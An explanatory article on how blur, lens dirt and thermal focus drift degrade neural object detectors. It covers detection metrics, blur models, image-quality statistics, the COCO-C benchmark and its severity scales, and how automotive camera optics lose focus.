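# How Blur and Lens Degradation Affect the Reliability of Neural Object Detectors

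## Object detectors, degraded images and the statistics that describe them

An object detector is a neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs a box around each object it finds. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "boat", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find cars and people on the road, ships use them to find other vessels, and mobile robots use them to find objects they must avoid or pick up.

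Most detectors learn from carefully taken photographs. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) pointed out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that the large public image collections draw on photo-sharing sites, where people upload the best of several shots, and that researchers test their networks on held-out pictures from the same collections. A camera on a car bumper cannot retake a shot when its lens drifts out of focus, the road shakes it or mud lands on the glass. Detectors miss more objects in the resulting images. Engineers would like to know how many more, whether an image check that takes little computation can warn them in time, and whether discarding the bad images or cleaning them up recovers the missed objects.

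### How researchers score a detector

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have already drawn around every real object. They usually measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a hit under the common threshold of 0.5 but a miss under a stricter threshold of 0.75. If the pedestrian's box were only 20 pixels wide and 50 high, the same 10-pixel error would give an IoU of 0.33, a miss under both thresholds. An error of a given number of pixels therefore lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones.

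The predicted class must also be correct, and each real object can be matched to only one box, so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as a mistake.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a set of test images holds five pedestrians and a detector draws six boxes, with these confidence scores: 0.95 (right), 0.90 (right), 0.80 (wrong), 0.70 (right), 0.40 (right) and 0.30 (wrong). The detector misses the fifth pedestrian. Precision and recall then depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box.

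| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% |

Raising the threshold can only remove boxes, so recall either falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because wrong boxes tend to have lower scores than correct ones, but it can also fall. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.50 removes a correct box but keeps the wrong box scored 0.80, so precision and recall both fall.

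Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a confidence threshold. The calculation goes through the boxes in order of decreasing confidence and records the precision each time another pedestrian is detected. Here the values are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5. By convention, each value is replaced by the highest precision at that recall or any higher recall, which raises the 3/4 to 4/5. Each of the five pedestrians has a weight of one fifth, and the one without a box contributes zero, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0) / 5 = 0.72. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. COCO is a large public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and COCO-style benchmarks also average AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

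AP uses confidence scores only to rank boxes, so it can miss a drop in confidence caused by blur. If blur halves every confidence score in the example and changes nothing else, the boxes stay in the same order and AP is still 0.72. But a car whose software uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 now keeps no boxes, and its recall drops from 60% to zero. A published loss in mAP can therefore be smaller than the loss in a working system, so it's worth checking which of the two an experiment measured.

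A detector can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on 1,006 frames from a video of wild birds. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, found 90% of the birds, but only 45% of its boxes were right. YOLO26, a fast one-stage design, found 89% of the birds, and 97% of its boxes were right. Faster R-CNN still had the higher mAP over the ten IoU rules, 0.47 against 0.36, because its boxes fitted the birds more tightly. YOLO-World, a detector that takes its classes as text, was tested without any training on these birds. It found fewer than one bird in a hundred, although nine in ten of its boxes were right.

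### What blur does to an image

The standard description of a blurred image is short:

y = k ∗ x + n

Here x is the sharp image a perfect camera would have taken, y is the image the real camera produces, k is the blur kernel, or point spread function, and n is noise. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using the weights in the kernel. The kernel is also the patch that a single bright point becomes when the lens or movement spreads it. *A survey on facial image deblurring* (2023) and *Deep Image Deblurring* (2022) both give this model on the condition that the blur is uniform across the frame.

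*SMFD-UNet* (2026), a paper on repairing blurred faces, works through an example with a blur kernel of three equal weights of one third in a row. Three neighbouring pixels with grey values 20, 30 and 40 average to 30, so the middle pixel keeps its value. At a hard edge with values 0, 0 and 255, the same kernel raises the middle pixel from 0 to 85. This kind of averaging therefore changes abrupt steps but leaves smooth slopes untouched.

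The shape of the kernel depends on what causes the blur. In defocus blur, the lens spreads each point of light into a small image of the lens opening, usually a disk. Vasiljevic and colleagues, who used such kernels to measure how much accuracy image classifiers lose, describe the disk as growing in proportion to the object's distance from the plane of focus. The same image can therefore contain a sharp car and a blurred pedestrian at a different distance.

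Motion blur comes from movement during the exposure, and its kernel is the path a point traces across the sensor. *BAD-Gaussians* (2024), a paper on building three-dimensional scenes from blurry photographs, describes motion blur as the average of all the sharp images the camera would have taken at successive instants while the shutter was open. An object crossing the image at 300 pixels per second smears over 10 pixels in a 1/30-second exposure and over 1 pixel in a 1/300-second exposure. Night driving is prone to motion blur because low light requires long exposures. If the camera is steady, only the fast-moving object blurs, but camera shake blurs the whole background. *Deep Image Deblurring* notes that a fast object at an out-of-focus distance can have both motion blur and defocus blur.

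Gaussian blur has a bell-shaped kernel and no single physical cause. Researchers like it because one number, the width of the bell, sets its strength, and a simple formula describes its effect on detail. An image can be treated as a sum of striped patterns, some coarse and some fine. A Gaussian kernel of width s multiplies the contrast of each pattern by exp(−s²ω²/2), where ω, the fineness of the stripes, is 2π divided by the number of pixels after which they repeat. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models* (2026) uses this relation to recover the width of an unknown blur from an image. With a width of 2 pixels, stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 95% of their contrast, those that repeat every 16 pixels keep 73%, and those that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1%.

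The other kernels also remove fine detail first, for the same reason. Averaging over a few pixels barely changes a pattern that varies slowly, but it mixes the light and dark stripes of a fine one. Unlike the Gaussian, disk and box kernels don't always remove more contrast as the detail gets finer. The three-pixel average completely removes stripes that repeat every three pixels, but it leaves stripes that repeat every two pixels with a third of their contrast and with black and white swapped.

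The weights in a blur kernel add up to one, so blur spreads light around without changing the image's average brightness, apart from small effects at the edges. The sensor adds most of the noise after the lens and movement have blurred the image, so blur weakens fine detail without reducing that noise. Once a pattern is weaker than the noise, sharpening software cannot reliably recover it.

### Dirt on the lens and objects in the way

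Things can also block the camera's view. Occlusion occurs when one object in the scene hides part or all of another, as when a lorry hides half of a pedestrian. Lens obstruction occurs when something on the lens blocks the view, and soiling is the narrower term for mud, dust, water or frost on the lens. In an image, the lorry has a crisp outline and hides everything behind it, while a thin splash of dirt on the lens appears as a soft, half-transparent patch, often with the edges of the scene still visible through it.

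This happens because each point in the scene sends light through the whole width of the lens opening, and the lens focuses that light onto one spot on the sensor. A speck on the front glass blocks only part of the light from each point. If the opening is 4 mm across and the speck 1 mm, the speck blocks at most a sixteenth of the light from any one point, and it dims many neighbouring points at once. In optical terms, the dirt is far out of focus while the scene behind it is sharp.

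Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, turned this into a formula:

I = I₀ · (a ∗ k) + s ∗ k

I₀ is the clean image, a is the fraction of light that the dirt lets through at each point, s is the stray light that the dirt scatters into the camera, and k is the very wide kernel that blurs the dirt layer but not the scene. The formula multiplies each pixel of the clean image by a smooth map of how much light gets through, then adds a smooth glow. To test the formula, the researchers projected shifting checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares emitted no light, so any light the camera recorded there was scatter. When the researchers added the separated parts back together, the sum matched a photograph of the fully lit scene with a mean error of 0.6%.

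Suppose a patch of the scene has stripes with grey values of 20 and 220, and the dirt passes 60% of the light and adds a glow of 50. The stripes then appear at 62 and 182. Their edges stay in the same places, but the difference between them shrinks from 200 to 120, while the mean barely changes, from 120 to 122. Dirt darkens an image by blocking light and brightens it by scattering light. When these effects roughly cancel, a check on mean brightness cannot detect the dirt.

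Dirt that lets no light through hides the scene completely instead of covering it with a soft veil, and a lump of mud wider than the lens opening can do this. The effect also depends on how far the dirt is from the lens. In *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, Li and Cao (2025) photographed scenes through a dirty glass plate 3 to 12 cm in front of the lens, roughly where a windscreen sits in front of a dashcam. Thick matter such as raindrops, muddy water and small fragments produced patches with a dark, opaque middle and a blurry margin that still let part of the scene through. Repairing the margin is a deblurring problem, but software can only fill the middle with a plausible guess based on the surroundings.

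Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Li and Cao reserve "occlusion" for dirty glass a short way in front of the camera, and use "obstructions" for things like fences that stand near the target. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), which adds artificial dirt, water blur and scratches to pictures from a well-known driving dataset, calls all three "camera occlusion". Anyone who compares results across papers therefore has to check what was physically in the way.

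### Brightness, contrast, entropy and sharpness

A program that assesses an image before the detector runs has very little time, so engineers use statistics that need only one pass over the pixels. Four of these are common.

Brightness is the mean grey value, from 0 for black to 255 for white in an ordinary 8-bit image. Contrast is most commonly the standard deviation of the grey values, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. Arriaga Santana and colleagues computed both over the full frame and inside the true box around each bird. The choice matters because their birds typically filled about 0.3% of the frame, so a bird could be dark or washed out without visibly changing the full-frame value. The true boxes aren't available to a monitor running on a vehicle, which can use only the full frame and perhaps the boxes the detector drew.

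Entropy measures how evenly the pixels spread over the possible grey values:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the grey values that occur, and p is the share of pixels that have each value. A uniform grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose pixels split evenly between two values has 1 bit. The maximum for an 8-bit image is 8 bits, which *Shannon Entropy based Randomness Measurement and Test for Image Encryption* (2011) uses as a target for encrypted pictures, because good encryption makes all 256 grey values equally common. Software packages differ in what they count, so entropy figures from two studies aren't always comparable. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024), for instance, uses a lightness scale modelled on human vision.

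The entropy formula uses how many pixels have each value and ignores where they are. Larkin (2016), in *Reflections on Shannon Information*, called the measure "totally blind to any spatial structure" and noted that an image of evenly distributed random dots has the same entropy as a gentle gradient from dark to light. *Computing spatial information from Fourier coefficient distributions* (2009) shows a photograph of a flower, the same pixels sorted from brightest to darkest, and the same pixels in random order. All three images have the same histogram and therefore the same entropy.

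Laplacian variance, the usual sharpness score, depends on how the pixel values are arranged. The Laplacian at each pixel is the sum of its four neighbours (left, right, above and below) minus four times the pixel itself. It is zero where brightness is constant or changes evenly, and large at an abrupt edge. The score is the variance of these values over the image. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026), which uses the score to check the output of image generators, notes that adding the same amount to every pixel leaves it unchanged. But if the light halves and every grey value halves with it, the score falls to a quarter, even though the focus has not changed.

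Two tiny images illustrate the differences. The first is eight columns wide, with the left four columns black (0) and the right four white (255). Its mean is 127.5 and its entropy is 1 bit. The second is a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. It has the same mean and entropy because half of its pixels are black and half are white.

Suppose the first image is blurred by averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours, with the outermost columns repeated beyond the edge. The columns become 0, 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255, 255. The image now has four grey values instead of two, with shares of 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8, and the entropy rises to about 1.81 bits. Averaging the checkerboard over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels turns the whole image the same grey, because every block holds two black pixels and two white ones, wherever it lies. The entropy drops to 0. The three-pixel average turns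 the checkerboard's black pixels into 170 and its white pixels into 85, and the entropy stays at exactly 1 bit.

| Image | Mean | Contrast | Entropy (bits) | Laplacian variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half black, half white | 127.5 | 127.5 | 1.00 | 16,256 |
| The same after a three-pixel average | 127.5 | 112.4 | 1.81 | 1,806 |
| Checkerboard | 127.5 | 127.5 | 1.00 | 1,040,400 |
| The same after a three-pixel average | 127.5 | 42.5 | 1.00 | 115,600 |
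| The same after a 2 by 2 average | 127.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The checkerboard figures assume that the pattern carries on past the edges.)

None of these blurs changes an image's overall brightness. Entropy can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the scene and the kernel. Photographs in which it rises are easy to find, because blur adds new grey values wherever a few flat areas meet at hard edges, as with road markings or a ship against a plain sky. A rule that flags low-entropy images would miss these photographs once they are blurred.

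Laplacian variance falls in every case, as a sharpness score should, and the three-pixel average cuts it to exactly a ninth in both images. However, the blurred checkerboard still scores about seven times as high as the half-and-half image in perfect focus. A single cut-off for "too blurred" set between those scores would pass the blurred image and reject the sharp one, so the score works best for comparing views of much the same scene.

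Focusing is such a task, and Memon, Unar and Memon (2016) compared the two statistics on it directly in *Image Quality Assessment for Performance Evaluation of Focus Measure Operators*. They simulated 60 pictures of a cone, each focused at a different depth. To estimate how far away each small patch of the cone was, they found the picture in which a given score peaked for that patch. Of the eight scores they tried, the best produced depth maps with a mean squared error of 18.7. Laplacian variance was close behind at 19.4, and histogram entropy came last at 44.1. The test used one synthetic object without noise, so the exact figures won't carry over to a road, but the order is as expected from the arithmetic above.

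Noise makes the sharpness score unreliable. *A Fractional Variational Approach to Spectral Filtering Using the Fourier Transform* (2025) found that noise raises both entropy and a related sharpness score, based on the difference between neighbouring pixels, because random speckle resembles many small edges. Independent noise with a standard deviation of σ grey levels adds 20σ² to the Laplacian variance, so noise of 10 grey levels adds 2,000, which is more than the entire score of the blurred half-and-half image in the table. A camera that raises its gain at dusk can produce frames that are both blurred and noisy, and these may well score higher for sharpness than cleaner frames with the same blur.

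## Blur added in software: the COCO-C benchmark and its successors

The easiest way to measure how blur affects a network is to blur already labelled photographs in software. The objects don't move, so the labels still apply, and researchers can test the same photograph at any strength of blur.

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture but draw no boxes. They took 10,000 images from ImageNet, ten from each of its 1,000 categories, and ran them through four well-known networks after adding blur, noise or compression, or lowering the contrast. The blur was Gaussian, with widths from 1 to 9 pixels. All four networks lost much of their accuracy even at moderate blur. At a width of 2 pixels, for example, the VGG-16 network mistook a Persian cat for a toy poodle. JPEG compression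 did little harm until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

Dodge and Karam then compared VGG-16's internal responses to the sharp and blurred images of the cat. The responses of the first layer, which applies small filters directly to the pixels, changed only slightly. Those of the last convolutional layer changed a great deal, so small differences had grown through the network. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggested that the networks may rely on textures, which blur removes, but a single image is weak evidence for this.

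### The design of COCO-C

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) extended the method to detectors by adapting software from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for classifiers. The software damages an image in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. They sort these "corruptions" into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The blur group includes defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur (which imitates a camera zooming in during the exposure) and glass blur (which imitates frosted glass by jumbling nearby pixels).

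Michaelis and colleagues left Gaussian blur out of the benchmark's 15 corruptions and set it aside, with three others, for developers to use while tuning their detectors. They also asked developers not to train on any of the 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector performs on corruptions that were not in its training data.

They applied the software to three collections: PASCAL VOC, with fairly simple everyday photographs; COCO; and Cityscapes, with street scenes that contain many small objects. The damaged versions are PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. Two numbers sum up a detector's results:

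mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P(c, s) is the detector's average precision under corruption c at severity s. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is therefore the plain average of 75 tests, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that survives. For Faster R-CNN with a standard 50-layer backbone (the part of the network that turns pixels into features), the results were:

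| Test images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

(The PASCAL figures use the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, and the others average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.)

Scores fell most on the street scenes. Small objects probably explain much of this, since a blur of fixed width covers a larger part of a small object, and a small error in the position of its box lowers the score more. On COCO-C, the best detector in the study, Hybrid Task Cascade, kept 65% of its score on clean images.

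An average of 75 tests can hide large differences between individual results. It also includes at least one flaw in the benchmark itself. The elastic transform corruption bends the image but leaves the labelled boxes where they were, so a detector that correctly locates a bent object can still lose points.

Michaelis and colleagues tested whether performance on images damaged in software is related to performance in natural conditions. A detector trained on clear-weather driving images kept 99% of its score on images labelled rainy, many of which showed only wet roads, and 85% on snowy ones. A detector trained on daytime images kept 72% at night. Training on a mixture of ordinary and artificially restyled images raised scores both on the benchmark and in these conditions, which the researchers took as a sign that the two sets of scores are connected. None of the tests used an out-of-focus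 or shaking camera, so the connection remains untested for blur.

Larger changes to the pixels did not predict larger losses in detection performance. Across the corruptions on PASCAL-C, they went with slightly better detection (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and added brightness alter almost every pixel but preserve local structure, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels and greatly reduces performance.

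### What each kind of blur costs

Two papers on adjusting a detector while it runs, *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) and *VLOD-TTA* (2025), report COCO-C scores for each type of blur. The scores below are for the detectors before any adjustment. Grounding DINO, like YOLO-World, takes its classes as text. For comparison, the last column gives the same detectors' scores on brightened images, a corruption that barely affects them.

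| Detector | Measure | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | mAP | 12.9 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 38.4 |
| Grounding DINO | mAP | 16.8 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 6.7 | 44.1 |
| YOLO-World | AP at IoU 0.5 | 22.6 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 10.1 | 47.3 |

YOLO-World scored 51.9 on clean images and kept 44% of that score under defocus blur, 26% under motion blur, 19% under zoom blur and 12% under glass blur. Faster R-CNN averaged 7.9 over the four blurs and 15.9 over all 15 corruptions. The 15.9 average is lower than the 18.2 that Michaelis and colleagues measured with a similar detector across all five severities, so these images were probably corrupted at the higher severity levels.

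A stronger backbone helps less against blur than against other corruptions. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN stronger backbones, its clean score rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its mPC rose by about as much, from 18.2 to 23.4. Corruptions thus lowered the score by about the same number of points whichever backbone was used, but the researchers named the blur types as the exception. In *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model*, replacing the 50-layer backbone with a 101-layer one added 3.4 points on brightened images and 3.6 in fog, but only 2.2 under defocus blur, 1.8 under motion blur and 0.6 under zoom blur. A likely reason is that a stronger backbone makes better use of fine detail, most of which blur removes.

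### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved since 2019, but they still lose a similar number of points on COCO-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on training networks to withstand corruption, reports baseline scores for ordinary versions of several detectors. Faster R-CNN fell from 37.6 on COCO to 17.5 on COCO-C, YOLOv5s from 39.8 to 19.9, and YOLOv8s from 46.1 to 25.5. Each lost about 20 points, but YOLOv8s kept 55% of its clean score and Faster R-CNN 47%, mainly because YOLOv8s started higher.

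Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, tested four more recent detectors while developing an image-quality monitor. These were three medium-sized one-stage detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLOv11, and the transformer-based RT-DETR. They gave each COCO validation image one corruption and kept the pairing fixed as they raised the severity from 1 to 5, so that image content could not explain the change. The mAP of all four detectors fell steadily as severity rose, and the curves had much the same shape. When they ran YOLOv10 on each corruption separately, the loss varied widely between corruptions.

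These curves may understate the loss in a working system, because confidence can drop without lowering mAP. Becker and colleagues kept every box with a confidence score above 0.001, which is right for calculating mAP but far below the thresholds that vehicles use.

*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), a comparison of several YOLO versions, found that models trained on COCO performed well under mild blur and changes in brightness. They did worse under strong blur and noise, which destroy detail.

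Low resolution also removes detail from photographs, and it may harm detectors as blur does. In *Image quality and object detection performance*, Bergstrom and Messinger (2024) varied resolution, blur and noise and measured the mAP of detectors trained only on good images and of detectors trained further on poor ones. They then tried to fit the results with the general image quality equation, which imaging engineers use to predict how useful an aerial or satellite picture will be to a human analyst. Its inputs are the ground distance between neighbouring pixels, the steepness of edges and the signal-to-noise ratio.

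Bergstrom's dissertation on the same questions, *Understanding Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision* (2023), reported that performance fell smoothly with blur and noise but was fairly insensitive to resolution under a range of conditions. The form of the equation could predict the losses, although several less established models did as well or better. Networks also performed well on poor images after suitable training, so the large losses on COCO-C are partly due to its rule against training on the corruptions.

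### Severity levels that do not match

Papers often describe blur by a name and a level, such as "Gaussian blur, severity 3". *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) examines what such labels mean by applying several toolkits to COCO images and measuring how much each level changes them. One toolkit is the ImageNet-C software behind COCO-C. Another comes from ARNIQA, a network that rates image quality, and its levels are based on visible differences in quality rather than on making networks fail.

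The table gives their results as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A higher value means a smaller change. At 27.5 decibels the typical error is about 11 grey levels out of 255, and at 50 it is less than one.

| Blur | Toolkit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ImageNet-C | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian | ARNIQA | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
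| Motion | ImageNet-C | 23.8 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| Motion | ARNIQA | 50.0 | 32.4 | 27.7 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Defocus | ImageNet-C | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Glass | ImageNet-C | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Zoom | ImageNet-C | 19.1 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |

ARNIQA's Gaussian blur leaves the image almost unchanged at level 1. Its level 3 roughly matches ImageNet-C's level 1, and its level 4 matches level 2. The gap is wider for motion blur, where ARNIQA's strongest level changes the pixels about as much as ImageNet-C's weakest. A detector that withstands motion blur up to severity 5 in ARNIQA might therefore fail at severity 2 in ImageNet-C.

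A second measure, LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare two images, aligns the two Gaussian scales in nearly the same way as the first. A third, structural similarity, contradicts both by rating ARNIQA's level 3 as a larger change than ImageNet-C's level 5, so the researchers may have calculated it with different settings for the two toolkits.

The levels are uneven within a single toolkit too. In ImageNet-C, glass blur changes the pixels slightly less at level 2 than at level 1, and zoom blur at level 1 changes them more than defocus blur at level 5. Part of the apparent harm from zoom blur may therefore come from the settings the toolkit's makers chose. Those settings don't explain the harm from glass blur. At level 5, glass blur and defocus blur have almost the same PSNR, yet Faster R-CNN scored 4.7 under glass blur and 12.9 under defocus blur. Glass blur jumbles pixels, which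 seems to harm detectors in a way that PSNR doesn't measure.

Becker and colleagues say their measurements describe the image and do not predict how well a detector will perform. They recommend that anyone publishing a robustness test name the toolkit, its severity levels and the measured strength of the damage.

### Blur before and after the image shrinks

Most detectors first resize the camera image to a fixed input size, which changes how much of the blur reaches the network. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, encountered this problem in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They showed the models images that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and tested whether blur and noise made a model more likely to answer "parrot". They measured this effect by fitting a statistical model in which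 one weight represented the influence of image clarity.

Three of Vankadaru and DuTell's models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. When they degraded the full-size picture, the clarity weights for these models were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01, which suggests that blur and noise hardly mattered. When they shrank the picture first and then degraded it, the weights rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. In the first test, shrinking had removed most of the damage before the picture reached the network. They conclude that researchers should state blur in pixels of the model's input. They did not test detectors, but the arithmetic of resizing is the same.

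In one row of a camera image, a hard edge might consist of eight black pixels (0) followed by a run of white ones (255). Replacing each pixel with the average of itself, the two pixels to its left and the one to its right blurs the edge into a ramp with values 0, 64, 128, 191, 255. Averaging each block of four pixels then shrinks the row fourfold.

| Row | Values around the edge | Largest step |
|---|---|---|
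| Sharp, then shrunk | 0, 0, 255, 255 | 255 |
| Blurred, then shrunk | 0, 16, 207, 255 | 191 |
| Shrunk, then blurred | 0, 64, 128, 191, 255 | 64 |

Blurring the image before shrinking it leaves the edge with 75% of its steepness, while applying the same blur after shrinking leaves 25%. Even this example favors the sharp image, because the edge falls exactly between two blocks. If the edge falls in the middle of a block, the sharp row shrinks to 0, 0, 128, 255 and the blurred row to 0, 0, 96, 255, so the blurred edge is no softer than the sharp one.

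Gaussian blur behaves the same way. Shrinking the image fourfold reduces a blur 4 camera pixels wide to 1 input pixel. Stripes that repeat every 8 input pixels then keep 73% of their contrast, but they would keep less than 1% if the blur were 4 input pixels wide.

Shrinking an image removes the fine detail that blur damages rather than restoring it. Sharp images lose the same detail, so the sharp and blurred versions end up looking alike. Shrinking also makes every object smaller. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels high in the camera image is 10 pixels high at the detector's input, which may be too small to detect however good the lens is. A system that cuts the camera image into tiles and runs the detector on each at full size keeps the pedestrian 40 pixels high, but it also keeps all the blur.

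COCO-C largely avoids the shrinking problem because COCO photographs are at most 640 pixels on their longer side. The 2026 tests of YOLO and RT-DETR used an input size of 640, so the blur kept about its original width. Michaelis and colleagues enlarged COCO images until the shorter side measured 800 pixels, which stretches a 4-pixel blur in a 640 by 480 photograph to almost 7 pixels. If a car camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and the detector's input size is 640, a 4-pixel blur shrinks to 1.3 pixels. Anyone who applies a COCO-C blur threshold to such a camera needs to convert it first.

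### Software blur and a real lens

Uniform software blur is good for controlled comparisons. A researcher can test two detectors on exactly the same images and find the blur width, in input pixels, at which each begins to miss objects. Uniform blur is less useful for predicting how a particular lens will behave, because a real lens doesn't apply one kernel to the whole frame. Its defocus depends on the distance to each object, and its aberrations usually make the corners softer than the centre. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that withstands a benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail under real defocus or motion blur that looks much the same.

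A lens blurs the light before the sensor adds most of its noise, but software blurs a finished photograph, including its noise. Averaging over 4 by 4 pixels cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter, so the software-blurred picture has less noise than one from a camera with the same blur. This probably makes the benchmark too easy to represent dark scenes, where noise is strong.

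Bright lights show another difference. Suppose a distant headlamp covers one pixel and is 20 times as bright as the sensor can record. If a real lens spreads its light evenly over 25 pixels, each receives 80% of the maximum, and the image contains a bright disk with a grey value of about 204. In a sharp photograph the sensor has already cut the headlamp off at 255. Software that spreads this value over 25 pixels leaves a faint smudge with a value of about 10. A detector tested on the second image has never faced the glare that the first would produce at night. (The example assumes that grey values rise in proportion to light. Most cameras also apply a tone curve, which moves software blur further from the real thing.)

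Finally, the severity scale has no physical unit. Level 3 of defocus blur doesn't correspond to a known lens shift in micrometres or a known camera temperature. An engineer can learn from COCO-C that a detector loses much of its accuracy at that level, but has to measure a car's camera to find out whether it will ever produce that much blur.

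## Cameras that drift out of focus: measurements on pedestrians and cars

Most car cameras have no autofocus. The manufacturer moves the lens until the image is sharp, then fixes the lens in place. After that, the focus depends on the camera's materials keeping their shape. A shift of a few hundredths of a millimetre is enough to blur the picture.

Light from a distant point leaves the lens as a cone that narrows to a tip at the plane of focus. If the sensor lies a distance δ in front of the tip or behind it, the cone lands on it as a disk of diameter

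c = δ / N

where N is the f-number, the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening. Take a camera with an f-number of 2 and pixels 2.1 micrometres (µm) across. A shift of 21 µm, about a fifth of the thickness of a sheet of paper, gives a disk 10.5 µm wide, or 5 pixels.

Car cameras have short focal lengths, so the blur disk is almost the same size for near and distant objects. If the focal length is 1,200 pixels (2.5 mm with these pixels), the image of an object 20 m away forms only a quarter of a micrometre behind that of an object 100 m away. Moving the sensor by 21 µm therefore blurs both by 5 pixels.

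### How engineers measure sharpness

The spatial frequency response (SFR) is the share of contrast that a camera keeps at each level of detail. The equivalent curve for a lens is the modulation transfer function (MTF), though many papers use the two names interchangeably. Engineers measure detail in line pairs per millimetre on the sensor or in cycles per pixel, where one pair or cycle is a dark stripe plus a light one. The finest pattern a sensor can record has 0.5 cycles per pixel, with each stripe one pixel wide. SFR50, or MTF50, is the frequency at which half the contrast remains, so a higher value means a sharper camera. The 5-pixel disk on its own gives an SFR50 of 0.14 cycles per pixel, or one cycle every 7 pixels.

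The usual test needs only a photograph of a straight edge between dark and light, tilted by a few degrees. The tilt makes the edge cross each row of pixels at a slightly different point within a pixel, so software can combine the rows into one brightness profile much finer than the pixel grid. The slope of this profile shows how widely the camera spreads a thin line, and a Fourier transform of the slope gives the SFR. *ARDÁN* (2024) applies this method, defined in ISO 12233, to edges that happen to appear in five public driving datasets, which include labelled objects but little information about lens sharpness.

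### How heat and age move the focus

Heat expands a lens barrel, which moves the glass elements apart, and it also changes how the glass bends light. Together, these two effects determine where the focus ends up, according to the lens maker Edmund Optics. Pandey, Unruh and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, simulated a production car lens at 85°C and checked the result by heating ten real samples. The best focus moved, and the MTF at 60 line pairs per millimetre changed by about 10 percent. The simulated lens also developed astigmatism and coma, lens errors that suggest the heat had tilted one or more elements.

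Cameras with small pixels tolerate less focus shift. A talk at AutoSens, a conference on vehicle sensors, reported that an 8-megapixel camera with 2.1 µm pixels degraded rapidly at around 60 to 65°C, although car cameras have to work from −40 to +105°C. The talk promoted an autofocus camera as the remedy, so the camera's makers had a reason to stress the problem.

Focus also doesn't always return to the same place after a temperature change. Optikos, which makes lens-testing equipment, describes a lens design whose focus at room temperature depended on whether the lens had just cooled down or warmed up. Every sample behaved this way, and a typical thermal model would not have predicted it. Software in a camera with such a lens could not determine the exact focus position from temperature alone.

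Cameras age mostly through repeated heating and cooling. Kühn, Pandey and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of package design of optic modules for automotive cameras*, distinguish between movement of the sensor relative to the lens and changes within the stack of lens elements. In their accelerated tests, vibration had a negligible effect on sharpness compared with temperature cycles. Pandey, Kühn and colleagues built a computer model of a camera module that includes the curing of the adhesive and the slow creep of the solder joints, both of which can leave parts slightly out of place.

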